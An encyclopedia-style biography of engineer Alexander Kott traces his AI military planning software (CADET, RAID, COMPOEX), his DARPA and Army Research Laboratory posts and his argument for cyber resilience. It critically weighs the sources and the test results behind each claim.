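# Alexander Kott's career: AI planning software, DARPA and the Army Research Laboratory

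## Education, posts and dates in the official biographies

Alexander Kott is an engineer who first applied artificial intelligence (AI) to industrial problems and later directed research for the US military. He managed programs at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), led a division of the US Army Research Laboratory (ARL), and then served as the laboratory's chief scientist.

DARPA funds defense research that companies, universities and other laboratories carry out. It organizes the work into fixed-term programs, each under a program manager who sets goals, estimates costs, and selects and supervises contractors. According to *Offices*, DARPA's account of its structure, the program managers work in six technical offices and plan and run a changing set of research programs. In a 2004 overview, from the time Kott worked there, DARPA described creating and disbanding offices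 as it changed direction. According to *Alexander Kott*, a speaker biography from the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics for a 2022 forum, his job at DARPA involved an annual budget of up to $30 million and more than 100 scientists and engineers at over 20 organizations.

ARL is the Army's laboratory for basic and early applied research, with headquarters in Adelphi, Maryland. It employs its own scientists and also funds outside teams. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018), by Kott and Philip Perconti, then the laboratory's director, puts its staff at about 2,000 civilian and military employees and its annual budget at over $1 billion. ARL consists of directorates, which contain divisions. Kott led the Network Science Division, which was part of the Computational and Information Sciences Directorate. The division had over 140 people,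 including on-site contractors, and worked on computer, communications, information and social networks.

The chief scientist reports to ARL's director. The duties are to help set the technical strategy, maintain the quality of the research and represent the laboratory to outside scientists. In Kott's time the chief scientist also chaired a council of more than 40 senior Army scientists, according to the appointment notice, the U.S. Army's *Army selects senior research scientist for cyber resiliency* (2020). Others held the post before and after Kott. Joseph Mait, an optics researcher, took it in 2013, according to *Optics Expert Garners Chief Scientist Post at ARL* (*Photonics.com*, 2013). The title is easy to confuse with "Army chief scientist", a more senior position at Army headquarters. Perconti held that position until May 2021, according to the U.S. Army's *Army chief scientist announces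 retirement* (2021).

Kott held the rank of senior research scientist (ST) at the same time as the chief scientist's job. The Army had fewer than 50 STs in 2020. It treated them as equivalent to general officers, and their task was to advise its leadership on science. Each ST has a subject, and Kott's was cyber resilience, the ability of a system to keep working and recover after an attacker has got in.

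### Education and an early interest in AI

Kott grew up outside the United States and studied engineering in college, according to the U.S. Army's interview-based profile *Army embraces resilience as cybersecurity strategy* (2020). None of the biographies names the country, the college or the first degree. The profile does not make clear whether Kott finished college before immigrating.

Kott received a PhD in mechanical engineering from the University of Pittsburgh in 1989, for research on AI approaches to the invention of complex systems. An older biography, the Potomac Officers Club's *Alexander Kott*, uses "innovative design" instead of the Army's "invention", which makes it a little clearer that the research concerned software that helps to design new systems. The biographies don't give the dissertation's title or describe its method.

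Some evidence suggests that design research of this kind carried over into Kott's military work. In *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, Kott and Ownby (2015) traced the core algorithm of CADET, Kott's battle-planning software, to an earlier "tree solver" for design problems. Both programs alternate between small steps of different kinds, so no part of the problem is finished before the next one starts. Whether the solver came out of the dissertation is not documented.

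Kott has dated his interest in AI to before his doctorate. He told the Army's interviewer that as an engineering student he was impressed by the idea that everything people know forms a single "complex network". He thought one could connect all of it and perhaps capture human intelligence in a computer. He called this probably the beginning of his interest in both AI and network science. He was speaking decades later, after he had run a network science division, so hindsight may have shaped his account. His doctorate does at least confirm that he was working on AI by the 1980s.

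### Three industry employers and few dates

The Army's profile mentions only an AI technology company for the years between Kott's immigration and his joining DARPA. Other biographies name more employers but give no dates for them.

The company is probably Carnegie Group of Pittsburgh, where Kott was director of research and development. The Potomac Officers Club, which hosts events for government contractors and officials, describes the work there and at Kott's other early employer as applying AI to engineering design and to planning and control in manufacturing, telecommunications and aviation. Ground, Kott and Budd (2016) wrote in *Coalition-based Planning of Military Operations* that work on CADET began at Carnegie Group in 1996, with money from a federal program for small businesses. They used "we" when describing the early choices, so at least one of the three was probably there at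 the start. Tech Monitor reported that Logica, a London computing consultancy, had agreed to buy the company for $35 million, and the agreement with the company's stockholders, Law Insider's *Tender Agreement* (1998), is dated 30 September 1998. Kott was therefore most likely director in the 1990s, but neither document mentions his job, and Logica may have kept the staff and their titles after the sale.

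The biographies give two names for the second employer. The Potomac Officers Club lists Kott as manager of an information technology research department at AlliedSignal in Morristown, New Jersey. Kott also names AlliedSignal in his own profile as a volunteer business mentor, SCORE's *Alexander Kott*. An author note from the DARPA years, preserved on a bookseller's site as The Portobello Bookshop's *Alexander Kott*, names Honeywell instead. Both names probably refer to the same employer, because AlliedSignal bought Honeywell in 1999 and took its name. A writer in the 2000s could reasonably have used the new name for a job at the old company, or Kott may still have been there when the name changed. It is unclear from the sources whether this job came before or after Carnegie Group. The author note lists Carnegie Group first, but nothing indicates that its list is chronological.

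Most of the official biographies omit BBN Technologies, a research company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that Xconomy credited with pioneering the Arpanet, the predecessor of the internet. The best evidence that Kott worked there is the address at the head of the paper by Ground and colleagues, which lists all three authors at a BBN office in Pittsburgh. The paper went online in 2016, when Kott had been at ARL for years, but the BBN address and the references to work from 2001 and 2002 suggest it was written around 2002. According to the author note, Kott directed research and development at BBN, as at the other two companies, but his exact title there is unknown.

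### Government posts

The dates from 2003 on are better supported. Both the Potomac Officers Club and Kott and Perconti give 2003–2008 for his time at DARPA. Kott and Ownby's paper, which also went online long after it was written, gives his address as DARPA in Arlington, Virginia, and describes a program that began there in the fall of 2004. The evidence for the end date is stronger because it comes from DARPA's own records. The agency's staff directory for January 2009 does not list Kott (DARPA, 2009).

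At ARL, Kott led the Network Science Division. He also served in the directorate above it, as acting associate director for science and technology in 2013 and as acting director in 2015. Only the Potomac Officers Club mentions these two acting posts. The next chief scientist on record after Kott is Scott Schoenfeld, a specialist in armor and projectiles. Schoenfeld took the post in 2023, according to the U.S. Army retirement notice *DEVCOM ARL Chief Scientist celebrates 30 years of service on retirement* (2025).

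| Dates | Post | Evidence for the dates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Probably 1990s | Director of research and development, Carnegie Group, Pittsburgh | Inferred from the start of CADET in 1996 and the company's sale in 1998 |
| Unknown, before 2003 | Manager, information technology research department, AlliedSignal (later Honeywell), Morristown | None |
| About 2002 | BBN Technologies, Pittsburgh; title unknown | Address in Ground and colleagues |
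| 2003–2008 | Program manager, DARPA | Kott and Perconti; Potomac Officers Club; absence from the 2009 directory |
| 2009–2016 | Chief, Network Science Division, ARL | Kott and Perconti; Potomac Officers Club |
| 2013 and 2015 | Acting posts in the directorate above the division | Potomac Officers Club |
| 2017 to 2023 at the latest | Chief scientist, ARL | Start from the U.S. Army; end inferred from Schoenfeld's appointment |
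| From 29 March 2020 | Senior research scientist (ST) for cyber resilience | U.S. Army |
| Unknown | Departure from ARL | None |

The biographies copy one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Kott and Perconti and the Potomac Officers Club both expand DARPA as the "Defense Advanced Research Programs Agency". The correct word is "Projects", and two writers are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently in otherwise near-identical sentences. The 2022 AIAA biography repeats, almost word for word, a text in APAN's *Future of Unmanned Ground Systems Webinar Biographies* (2020). Kott or ARL presumably supplied the wording each time.

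That hardly matters for some purposes. The Army is the best source on the ST appointment, since it made the appointment, announced it on 23 March 2020 and gave its effective date. It is also a good source on Kott's other titles at ARL. It is a weaker source on his jobs at private companies decades earlier, where it was most likely repeating what Kott had told it. The biographies are weaker still as evidence that Kott played a "key role" in starting large research programs, because an employer has good reason to be generous about credit and the phrase leaves out who else was involved and what each person did.

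### When the chief scientist post began and ended

The biographies disagree most visibly about when Kott moved from division chief to chief scientist. The Army dates his service as chief scientist from 2017, while Kott and Perconti, the Potomac Officers Club and the Journal of Information Warfare's *Alexander Kott* all give 2016 as the end of his time as division chief. The dates could both be right if he changed posts around the turn of the year. He was still division chief on 16 September 2016, when he gave a talk under that title for CSIAC (2016), a Defense Department information center.

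However, Vanderbilt University's *Alexander Kott* (2017), a notice dated 1 November for a lecture the next day, still listed him as chief of the Network Science Division. If Vanderbilt was right, Kott became chief scientist in the last weeks of 2017. The Army's year would still be correct, but the three biographies that give 2016 would be wrong by about a year.

The introduction was more likely out of date. Otherwise, Kott misdated his own recent change of job in a paper he wrote with Perconti, the laboratory's director, in July 2018, only eight months after the lecture. Texts of this kind can also keep old affiliations. The *Journal of Information Warfare* still lists Kott's former directorate at the top of his entry, above a paragraph that calls him chief scientist. The evidence therefore suggests that Kott left the division post in late 2016 and became chief scientist in 2017, probably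 early in the year, though no biography gives the month.

It is less clear when Kott's tenure as chief scientist ended. AIAA introduced him as chief scientist and ST in 2022, but it was reusing its 2020 text, so this is only moderate evidence that he still held both positions. Schoenfeld's appointment means the tenure ended no later than 2023. Kott's mentor profile on SCORE, a page with a 2025 copyright line, refers to his "tenure" as chief scientist as finished but doesn't give an end date. He may have left the laboratory when he gave up the post, or stayed on for a while as an ST.

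## Planning software and DARPA programs tested against military officers

Between the early 1990s and 2007, Kott built or managed several planning tools that researchers then tested with military officers, who served as judges or competitors. Nearly all the published results come from Kott and people who worked with him, but the papers give enough detail to check many of their conclusions.

### From engineering design to battle planning

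The "tree solver" that Kott and Ownby named as CADET's ancestor was the Configuration Tree Solver. Kott, G. Agin and D. Fawcett published it in 1992 as a technique for automated design and configuration, which means choosing components and fitting them together.

By the late 1990s Kott was also working on military transport. Kott, Saks and Mercer (1998), in *A New Technique Enables Dynamic Replanning and Rescheduling of Aeromedical Evacuation*, presented software for revising the plans that move military patients by air to hospitals. Under the existing process, about 60% of patients in the Persian Gulf War had ended up at the wrong destinations. *An Exploratory Prototype for Air Medical Evacuation Re-Planning*, from Carnegie Mellon University, describes a prototype built for comparison with a replanning module from Carnegie Group, where Kott worked. That module was presumably the same software,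 but the existence of a comparison doesn't show whether it solved the problem.

CADET kept the alternating steps of Kott's earlier tree solver. Its developers had also planned to use an elaborate scheduling method from his 1990s research, but they replaced it with simple priority rules, which ran faster and gave results that officers found easier to understand.

### How CADET expanded a course of action

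A course of action is a commander's high-level concept for an operation, usually a map sketch with a short written statement. The staff has to turn it into a plan that gives each unit its tasks, times, routes and supplies. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) reports that this takes three or four people two to eight hours for a division, which has about 12,000 soldiers and more than 3,000 weapons. The staff records the plan in a synchronization matrix, a table with time periods across the top and functions such as maneuver, logistics and intelligence down the side.

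The Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool (CADET) automated this step and left the concept itself to the commander. An officer entered 2 to 20 high-level tasks, along with the units on both sides, the terrain and any required timing. CADET couldn't finish the planning first and do the scheduling afterwards, because the decisions affect one another. A unit that arrives just after the enemy faces a different task from one that arrives just before. If it takes a longer route to avoid being seen, it arrives later and burns more fuel. The program therefore made a few decisions of each kind and then went round again:

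1. It picked the most important and most constrained tasks and used rules to break them into smaller ones. Each round added about 10–20 activities, roughly 5% of the finished plan.
2. It worked out the range of times at which each new activity could start and end.
3. It assigned the activities to units and time periods.
4. It chose routes with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding the best path through a network, and estimated casualties, equipment losses and supplies used.

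The second step narrows the range of times when each action can start. Suppose one unit must start seizing a hill between 30 minutes and two hours before another starts securing it. If the securing can start between hours 4 and 5, the seizing must start between hours 2 and 4.5. If the first unit can't get there before hour 3, that range narrows to hours 3 to 4.5.

CADET used action-reaction-counteraction rules, modeled on a method that Army staffs apply by hand, to account for the enemy's moves. In a forward passage of lines, for example, one unit moves through positions held by another friendly unit and then engages the enemy. Both units are vulnerable to artillery while this happens. When CADET expanded the task, it checked for enemy artillery within range of the crossing point and, if it found any, added an enemy "artillery fire" task to the plan. That triggered another rule, which added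 an intelligence task to locate the enemy guns and a "counter-battery fire" task to shoot back at them, if suitable units were available. CADET then estimated the losses and ammunition use from the exchange. The finished plan had friendly guns ready to respond within seconds of an artillery attack, although the commander had not mentioned one.

The chain stopped at the counteraction. Kott and colleagues found that going further produced too much detail, because each extra step depended on guesses about whether the earlier ones would happen. CADET almost never undid a decision. If it couldn't satisfy a constraint, it finished the plan anyway and highlighted the problem, since an officer might know a way around it or be willing to take the risk. The complete plan often had up to 500 detailed actions and took about 20 seconds to generate on a laptop.

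### The blind test of CADET

The main test probably dates from about 2002, since *A Knowledge-Based Tool for Planning of Military Operations* (Ground, Kott and Budd, 2002) already mentioned favorable comparisons with human planners. The fullest account, however, went online in 2016.

The developers took five brigade-level attack scenarios from Army exercises, along with the matrices staff officers had written by hand. They ran CADET on the same courses of action, and a retired officer then changed or deleted 2–3% of the entries. To hide the origin of the plans, the developers prepared each one in both a human style and a machine style, and added spelling mistakes to CADET's. Nine Army and Marine officers, from major to colonel and mostly on active duty, each reviewed four plans and graded them on a ten-point scale on which 5 meant typical Army quality.

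CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the human plans 4.4, with a standard deviation of about 2.0. CADET won two of the five scenarios, lost two and drew one, according to Ground and colleagues.

The difference in labor was much larger. CADET ran for less than two minutes and the retired officer's review took about 20 minutes, for a total of about 0.4 person-hours per plan. A human staff needed about 16 person-hours, a ratio of about 40 to 1. Kott and Ownby called this "almost two orders of magnitude", although two orders of magnitude would be 100 to 1.

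The human figure is also an estimate, because nobody had records of how long the original staffs worked. People familiar with similar exercises put it at four or five officers working for three or four hours. That gives 12 to 20 person-hours and a ratio of between 30 and 50. The commander's wait would fall by less, from three or four hours to about 22 minutes. The developers left out the time to enter the course of action because they expected that a staff would eventually receive it in digital form.

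CADET clearly saved labor, but the evidence that its plans matched the quality of the officers' plans is weaker. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove that they were equally good, especially in a small sample. Nine judges reviewed four plans each, for a total of 36 reviews, or about 18 for CADET and 18 for the officers. With a standard deviation of 2.0, the 95% margin of error on the difference is roughly 1.3 points. The data are therefore consistent with CADET being anywhere from 1.5 points worse than the officers to 1.1 points better.

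The formatting may have mattered as well. Kott and colleagues gave average grades for the plans in their original styles, and the other two averages follow approximately from their overall figures:

| Who made the plan | Human style | Machine style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Human staff | 3.9 | about 5.0 |
| CADET | about 4.0 | 4.4 |

CADET scored higher than the officers when both kept their original styles, 4.4 to 3.9. But the officers' plans scored highest of all after the developers tidied them up. With about nine reviews behind each average, this could easily be chance, but it's still a reason not to read much into CADET's lead. On the other hand, some judges disliked how long and detailed CADET's matrices were, apparently because they thought a staff had wasted time on them, so a shorter printout might have scored better.

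The test was also narrow. CADET's developers ran it themselves, the judges saw only plans on paper, and people had written the concept behind every plan. It measured how well the software, with light human editing, filled in the details of a plan, not whether the plan would have worked.

*AI on the Battlefield* (Rasch, Kott and Forbus, 2002) describes a more realistic experiment that the Army's Battle Command Battle Lab ran at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas. The lab tested CADET as part of ICCES, a larger set of planning aids. Two teams of eight officers did the same tasks, one by hand and the other with the software. The team using the software finished much faster, and its plans were of comparable quality. The lab had worried that such tools would make officers plan by the book and become predictable, but it found no evidence of this.

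This result is useful because the Army was in charge, but the laboratory had helped pay for CADET, and Kott co-wrote the paper. With only one team on each side, some of the difference could have come from the officers. The grades also didn't reflect that users struggled to read CADET's matrices, even though the format was familiar. The developers suspected that a matrix works well as shorthand for one's own thinking but poorly as an explanation of someone else's.

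Kott and Ownby also acknowledged that CADET's apparent ability to anticipate the enemy several moves ahead was "largely an illusion". CADET worked backward from key events in the commander's concept and couldn't look ahead by playing out alternatives. It couldn't devise a strategy, and it didn't reason about deception, soldiers' emotions and errors, or the way confusion and mistrust spread through a chain of command.

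### RAID and predictions during a battle

At DARPA, Kott's main job changed from developing software to choosing and supervising the people who developed it. The budget and staff figures in his AIAA biography cover several projects, so they don't show the size of any one program.

His best-documented program was Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making (RAID), which aimed to predict enemy actions during a battle. DARPA's 2004 call for proposals for the program lists Kott as the point of contact. RAID focused on infantry fighting irregular forces in cities, and it was meant to address some of what CADET left out, notably deception and the enemy's state of mind.

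RAID had two main modules, one that predicted the enemy's actions and one that looked for deception. Part of the prediction module estimated the morale and goals of enemy teams from their behavior, using a network of probabilities and simulated agents that played out possible futures. Another part treated the battle as a game and searched for good moves by both sides, using a few general rules to limit the search. Because the enemy's best move depends on what friendly troops do, this part also produced advice for the friendly commander. The deception module compared, among other factors, what the enemy would give up to attempt a trick with what it would gain if the trick worked.

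*Reading the Mind of the Enemy* (Ownby and Kott, 2006) reported two experiments from 2005 in a simulated city. The friendly side had 18 teams of four soldiers and five armored vehicles, and the enemy had 20 teams of three fighters. Each commander played the same scenario twice, several days apart, once with RAID and once with a staff of four experienced people, in varying order. Five experienced wargamers played the enemy, and in interviews afterwards they said they couldn't tell whether they had faced RAID or a staff.

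The commanders scored higher with RAID in 11 of 18 pairs of games. In the second experiment, the average scores were 75.5 with RAID and 72.3 with the staff, with a standard deviation of 10 points. Ownby and Kott gave the statistical significance as 81%, well short of the usual 95%. If RAID and the staff were equally likely to score higher in each pair, RAID would still come out ahead in at least 11 of 18 about 24% of the time. The scores are therefore encouraging for RAID, but the difference could easily be luck.

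RAID did better on some narrower measures. On average, its predictions of enemy positions were off by half as much as the staff's, and it identified demoralized or unenthusiastic enemy teams 10–15 minutes sooner. It showed no clear advantage in detecting deception, catching four of the enemy's nine attempted feints while the staff caught three.

The conditions probably favored the software. Both sides could see the position and strength of every unit, so the enemy could deceive only through misleading movements. Commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations, which was a sensible way to test the advice but did not show whether officers would have trusted it enough to follow it by choice.

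Later experiments made the enemy harder to see. Each side typically started with information on only 20–25% of the opposing force, according to Kott and Milks (2016), in *Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems*. They argued that the software's error alone is a poor measure of its quality, because it also depends on how well the enemy hides. Their solution was to compare the software with human experts who received the same reports. If S is the enemy's true situation, S′ the software's estimate and S″ the experts' estimate, the software passes when:

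P(|S − S′| < |S − S″|) > θ

The probability that the software's estimate is closer to the truth than the experts' has to exceed a chosen threshold, θ.

To measure error, Kott and Milks imagined a circle around each estimated enemy position and enlarged the circles until they contained half of the real positions. A smaller radius meant a better estimate. The radius was 76 meters or less in 60% of RAID's estimates and 115 meters or less in 60% of the staff's. It was 50 meters or less in 33.9% of RAID's estimates and 9.6% of the staff's.

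This is the best evidence for RAID, because the enemy was mostly hidden and the gap was large. But the measure ignores the half of the enemy force that each estimate located worst. Kott and Milks acknowledged that a cutoff of 60% instead of 50% could have changed the conclusions significantly.

They also reported that the Army was adopting RAID, and that a company commander and a battalion staff had used it in an exercise with real soldiers and vehicles at Fort Monmouth, New Jersey. For the adoption, they cited an interview with Kott and an article by him. These sources are reasonable evidence of the Army's plans in 2007 and 2008, but they don't independently confirm that RAID went into regular use.

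### Command experiments and COMPOEX

Experienced officers did worse than the RAID software, though both had the same information. In *Kinetic and Cyber*, Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015) attributed much of the difference to cognitive bias. Staff members often settled on a familiar pattern of enemy behavior and then discounted evidence against it.

They found something similar in Multicell and Dismounted Command and Control, a DARPA program that ran from 2004 to 2007. The program was almost certainly the source of the findings collected in *Battle of Cognition* (2007), which Kott edited, since the book came out of a joint research program of DARPA and the US military on the same subject. It is unclear whether Kott managed the DARPA program.

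The Army was then considering lighter vehicles that would rely on sensors and long-range weapons more than on armor. The experiments tested whether commanders could absorb all the information this approach would require. Soldiers sat in mock-up vehicles and fought simulated battles, while researchers compared the information available to them with what they understood. An information advantage over the enemy was a key predictor of the outcome. Yet commanders assessed the available information correctly only about 60% of the time, and more than half of all decisions were about getting more information.

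Talking to colleagues didn't reliably improve a commander's understanding. In one experiment, three of seven episodes of collaboration improved it, two distracted the commander from something more important, and two reinforced a mistake. Seven episodes are too few to estimate how often collaboration does harm.

Kott also worked on COMPOEX, a DARPA program for planning international interventions, such as preventing a civil war or rebuilding a country after one. Its software simulated how military, political and economic actions might affect one another. *An Experimental Evaluation of Computational Techniques for Planning and Assessment* (Kott, Hansberger and colleagues, 2015) describes four experiments in 2006 and 2007 as the work of "our team", which confirms that Kott was involved but not that he managed the program.

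In the first experiment, a team using conventional tools identified between 10 and 44 possible unfavorable effects of a plan, depending on the scenario, while teams using COMPOEX identified up to 313 significant effects. These categories aren't quite the same, and a longer list isn't necessarily more accurate. The experimenters said they had evaluated the teams' methods, not the quality of their solutions.

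The last experiment involved a hypothetical plan for a real operation. The COMPOEX team examined more than 400 actions in less than ten days, whereas a comparable staff without the software examined 150 in over two months. As with CADET, the gain in speed is more credible than any claim about quality, because nobody carried out the COMPOEX plan. Participants reported only moderate trust in the models and rated them as more useful for exploring possible effects than for predicting what would happen.

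## Leading research at the Army Research Laboratory, and work since

In 2009 Kott took over ARL's Network Science Division, which defended working computer networks as well as studying them. The division employed analysts alongside its scientists and engineers, and the AIAA biography lists threat analysis and security operations among its activities.

### Research alongside live network defense

Kott (2016), in *Overview of Cyber Science and Technology Programs*, described a service at ARL that defended the networks of hundreds of customers in the US military, in other parts of government and in industry. The service also gave researchers data from real networks. Analysts told scientists about the problems they met, the scientists used these to develop theories and tools, and the analysts then tried the tools in live operations.

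One of these problems was packet loss. Networks send data in small units called packets, and the sensors that watch for intruders can miss some of them. A detection method that works on a complete recording may do worse on an incomplete one, so ARL researchers studied how packet loss affected detection.

The best-known results were software. Interrogator is a set of tools for monitoring networks and detecting and analyzing intrusions. Researchers can quickly add experimental tools to it as plug-ins. ARL and several other organizations used it, and the laboratory developed a version, Interrogator-in-a-Box, for networks that move with troops. DShell helps investigators work out what happened in an attack. ARL researchers put an open-source version on GitHub, and it attracted collaborators from other countries.

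ARL also had a virtual laboratory, CyberVAN, that combined real Army applications with a simulation of units moving through difficult terrain. Kott thought it particularly useful for academics who wanted to test theoretical results.

Kott's overview credits the tools to ARL and its researchers, and none of this shows that he built them. The overview covers the whole laboratory, so some of the work may have come from outside his division. His job was to plan and run research programs. It is unclear whether he brought the researchers and analysts together or inherited the arrangement. The overview is a manager's description of his own organization, and it gives no figures for how many intrusions the tools caught or how they compared with commercial products.

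### The network science alliance

Kott's other main responsibility was research that ARL paid outsiders to do jointly with its own staff. In a collaborative research alliance, ARL scientists work on shared projects with a consortium of universities and companies, typically for five years with an option for five more. Consortia compete for the money. The Army Research Laboratory (2013) invited bids for its cyber security alliance on 14 March 2013, with short white papers due in April, full proposals due in July and the award planned for 30 September.

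The first alliance in Kott's time was the Network Science Collaborative Technology Alliance, which studied how computer, communications, information and human networks affect one another. In *RDECOM launches alliance to study network science*, Ferrare (2010) reported that the Army had chosen four institutions from a field of 18 and awarded the contract in September 2009. The contract could be worth more than $166 million over ten years.

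Each of the four led part of the research, according to the U.S. Army's *Army Research Lab invests in network science research*. Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute led the work on social and cognitive networks, the University of Illinois at Urbana-Champaign on information networks, and Pennsylvania State University on communications networks. BBN Technologies, where Kott had once worked, was responsible for bringing the research together. The alliance received $70 million over its first five years, about $15 million of which went to the Rensselaer center, according to Rensselaer's *Army Research Laboratory Extends Support of Research Into Social and Cognitive Networks* (2015).

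The Potomac Officers Club credits Kott with a "key role" in initiating the alliance, but the dates make that hard to assess. The cyber security competition was supposed to take about six and a half months from call to award. If the earlier competition took as long, it began around March 2009. Kott joined ARL sometime that year, so other people may have designed much of the program before he arrived.

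*Army Researchers Study Computer, Human Networks* (DeLeon, 2010) is better evidence that he ran the alliance, since it identified him as its manager as well as division chief. DeLeon put the alliance's size at about 27 universities, a few companies and about 200 researchers. By 2015, Rensselaer counted only 14 universities and three industrial laboratories. The membership may have shrunk, or the earlier figure may have included universities that took part without being formal members.

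Kott told reporters in 2010 that the Army's research had shown that the spread of influence, trust and beliefs through human networks was "at least partially predictable". He didn't say how accurate the predictions were, which matters if commanders are to act on them. ARL renewed the alliance in 2015, and it ran for almost ten years in all, according to the U.S. Army's *Technology alliance pushes boundaries of network science*. The renewal suggests that ARL was satisfied with the work, though it was judging a program it had started.

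### Cyber security, battlefield devices and the NATO group

The Cyber Security Collaborative Research Alliance was smaller. Its funding was $3.3 million to $5.2 million a year for at least five years, according to Defense One's *Army launches cyber research alliance* (2013). Penn State, which led the consortium, gave the total as $23.2 million for the first five years, plus another $25 million if ARL exercised its option to extend. The first figure averages about $4.6 million a year, which is within Defense One's range.

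Defense One also named Carnegie Mellon, Indiana University, UC Davis and UC Riverside as members of the alliance. Kott's 2016 overview refers to academics from "dozens of U.S. universities". The alliance may have grown, or he may have been counting more loosely.

Its researchers set out to develop a basic science of detecting attacks, estimating risk and changing a network's defenses quickly, along with the human side of all three. The Army expected some early results but was mainly looking 10 to 20 years ahead, according to the U.S. Army's *Army announces Cybersecurity Collaborative Research Alliance to explore underlying cyber science*. Patrick McDaniel, a Penn State professor, managed the consortium.

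The U.S. Army profile from 2020 calls Kott "a key figure" in starting this alliance, while the Potomac Officers Club says more modestly that his efforts helped. The timing supports such a role better here than it does for network science, because by 2013 he had led the division for about four years. However, the consortium also had its own leadership, as McDaniel's role shows.

The alliance began with new ways to detect intrusions and later moved toward less developed subjects, including deception (misleading attackers who have already got in) and adversarial learning (the study of machine learning when an opponent is trying to defeat it). In 2020 the Army expected the program to finish by September 2022. Kott said it had "changed the landscape of research in cybersecurity", but he had helped to start it, and the profile gives no evidence for the claim.

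According to the same profile, Kott had a "key role" in formulating two more programs. One was a research alliance on the Internet of Battlefield Things, the Army's name for networked devices that sense, compute and act on a battlefield. The other was a NATO-based research program on autonomous intelligent cyber-defense agents, software that would fight malware on a military system with little or no human help.

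In 2023, Kott and 11 co-authors published the second release of a reference architecture (a general design for others to build on) for these agents. *A cybersecurity AI agent selection and decision support framework* (2025), a paper from outside the group, cites it. The citation shows that other researchers know about the design, but not that anyone has put such an agent on a military network.

### Chief scientist and senior research scientist

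Kott had wider influence as chief scientist and chair of ARL's Senior Technical Council than he had as division chief, but it was probably less direct. The published duties concern strategy and standards more than running particular programs.

Kott's job included representing ARL to outsiders. In March 2020 he discussed the Internet of Battlefield Things and Army modernization on the Army podcast The Convergence, in the episode *Intelligent Battlefield of the Future with Dr. Alexander Kott* (2020). At a defense conference that MeriTalk covered, he argued that AI for complex battlefields needs different priorities from commercial AI.

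He also saw it as his job to "build bridges" to companies and universities. The means he mentioned included cooperative research agreements, under which a federal laboratory and an outside partner work together, and federal research funding for small businesses. Kott already knew this kind of funding from the recipient's side, because CADET had begun with it.

The ST post also made Kott the Army's principal scientific leader for national and international basic research programs in cyber resilience, according to the U.S. Army notice of his appointment.

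*Army Gears Up To Battle for Cyber Resilience*, an interview with Kott by the military communications trade association AFCEA, shows what he wanted to do in the position. He had just begun to reshape ARL's research. He wanted the cyber security alliance to study deception more rigorously, and he saw the beginnings of autonomous agents in a project to defend military vehicles. ARL was also starting a multi-university effort on cyber autonomy and had recently awarded $3 million for research on autonomous movement, which Kott thought would be useful for cyber defense too. Much of this work was already under way, so at first he probably changed ARL's emphasis more than its program.

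### The case for resilience over security

In the Army's 2020 profile, Kott said, "I think resilience is even more important than security." Resilience concerns what happens after attackers get past the security meant to keep them out.

Two incidents from his 2016 overview illustrate the difference, although he didn't use them for that purpose. Security worked in 1986, when passwords kept a hacker working for the Soviet Union out of the computers of the Army's Ballistic Research Laboratory, a predecessor of ARL. In 1988 the Morris worm, an early self-spreading program, got in and slowed the machines to a crawl. The managers disconnected them from the network, a crude form of recovery that cut off the laboratory as well as the worm.

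Kott starts from the premise that capable enemies will often get into Army systems whatever the Army does. Soldiers operate close to their adversaries, who can capture a device and turn it against its owners. The equipment has to be light and run on limited power, which leaves less computing capacity for defense. Connections change constantly as units move, and most of the people using the equipment aren't trained cyber defenders.

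He compared the situation to disease. People accept that most viruses and germs will get into their bodies, and what matters is whether the immune system can fight them off so that normal life can continue.

He had made a similar point about communications ten years earlier, in 2010, when he told reporters that cell phone towers on a battlefield would be attractive and vulnerable targets. He said the Army was therefore developing radio networks that didn't depend on any single tower or node. By the time of the AFCEA interview, he wanted networks that could also switch between physical channels, not all of them radio.

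In that interview, he said that one of the first things a sophisticated attacker will do is cut or fake the connection to outside defenders, so help from a remote security center may never arrive. He argued that the defense must therefore already be on the system, and that it must act faster than people can, which is why he favored autonomous agents. Most existing tools were "watchers" that raised an alarm and left the response to a human. Kott wanted "doers" that would fight the intruder and restore the system themselves.

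Kott acknowledged the main objection, that an agent with this much freedom could break software, crash a network or corrupt data. He answered that human defenders can make the same mistakes, and that waiting for them also carries risk. This is reasonable, but a person usually makes one mistake at a time, whereas the same faulty agent could be running on thousands of devices. The comparison with an immune system applies to this danger too, since immune systems sometimes attack the body they are meant to protect.

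The weaker part of the argument is the ranking. Germs do get in, but skin and clean water keep out many of them, and an immune system that had to face them all might not cope. The comparison is therefore a good reason to want resilience as well as security, but it doesn't show which should get additional funding.

Kott and Linkov (2021) wrote in *To Improve Cyber Resilience, Measure It* that people are not very good at measuring the security of systems and are even worse at measuring resilience. If so, nobody can yet show in numbers that resilience matters more. Kott himself concluded that measurement should come first because engineers can't improve what they can't measure.

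*Quantitative Resilience Modeling for Autonomous Cyber Defense* (2025), which cites several of Kott's papers, introduced a resilience metric and used it to evaluate defensive agents. Agents trained by trial and error significantly improved resilience when they combined rapid response with hardening, which makes a network more difficult to attack. This result supports Kott's interest in agents but also suggests that prevention and recovery work best together.

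In *Russian Cyber Onslaught was Blunted by Ukrainian Cyber Resilience, not Merely Security* (2024), Kott and his co-authors applied the argument to the war in Ukraine. They argued that Russian cyberattacks achieved little mainly because Ukraine recovered well from disruption, and only partly because its defenses were strong. They also described security and resilience as complementary, a more careful position than the 2020 ranking.

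Ukraine is a much better test than an analogy because the attacker was capable and the attacks were real. But either strong defenses or a poor Russian effort could explain why the Russian campaign failed. Determining the cause requires knowing how many attacks got through and how quickly the systems recovered, and both are hard for outsiders to establish during a war.

### An outside review of ARL

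Most judgments of Kott's time at ARL come from the Army or from Kott himself. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, provide a more independent view of the laboratory. For their *2024 Assessment of the DEVCOM Army Research Laboratory* (2025), a panel of outside experts spent three days at Adelphi in August 2024 reviewing research on networks, cyber security and computing.

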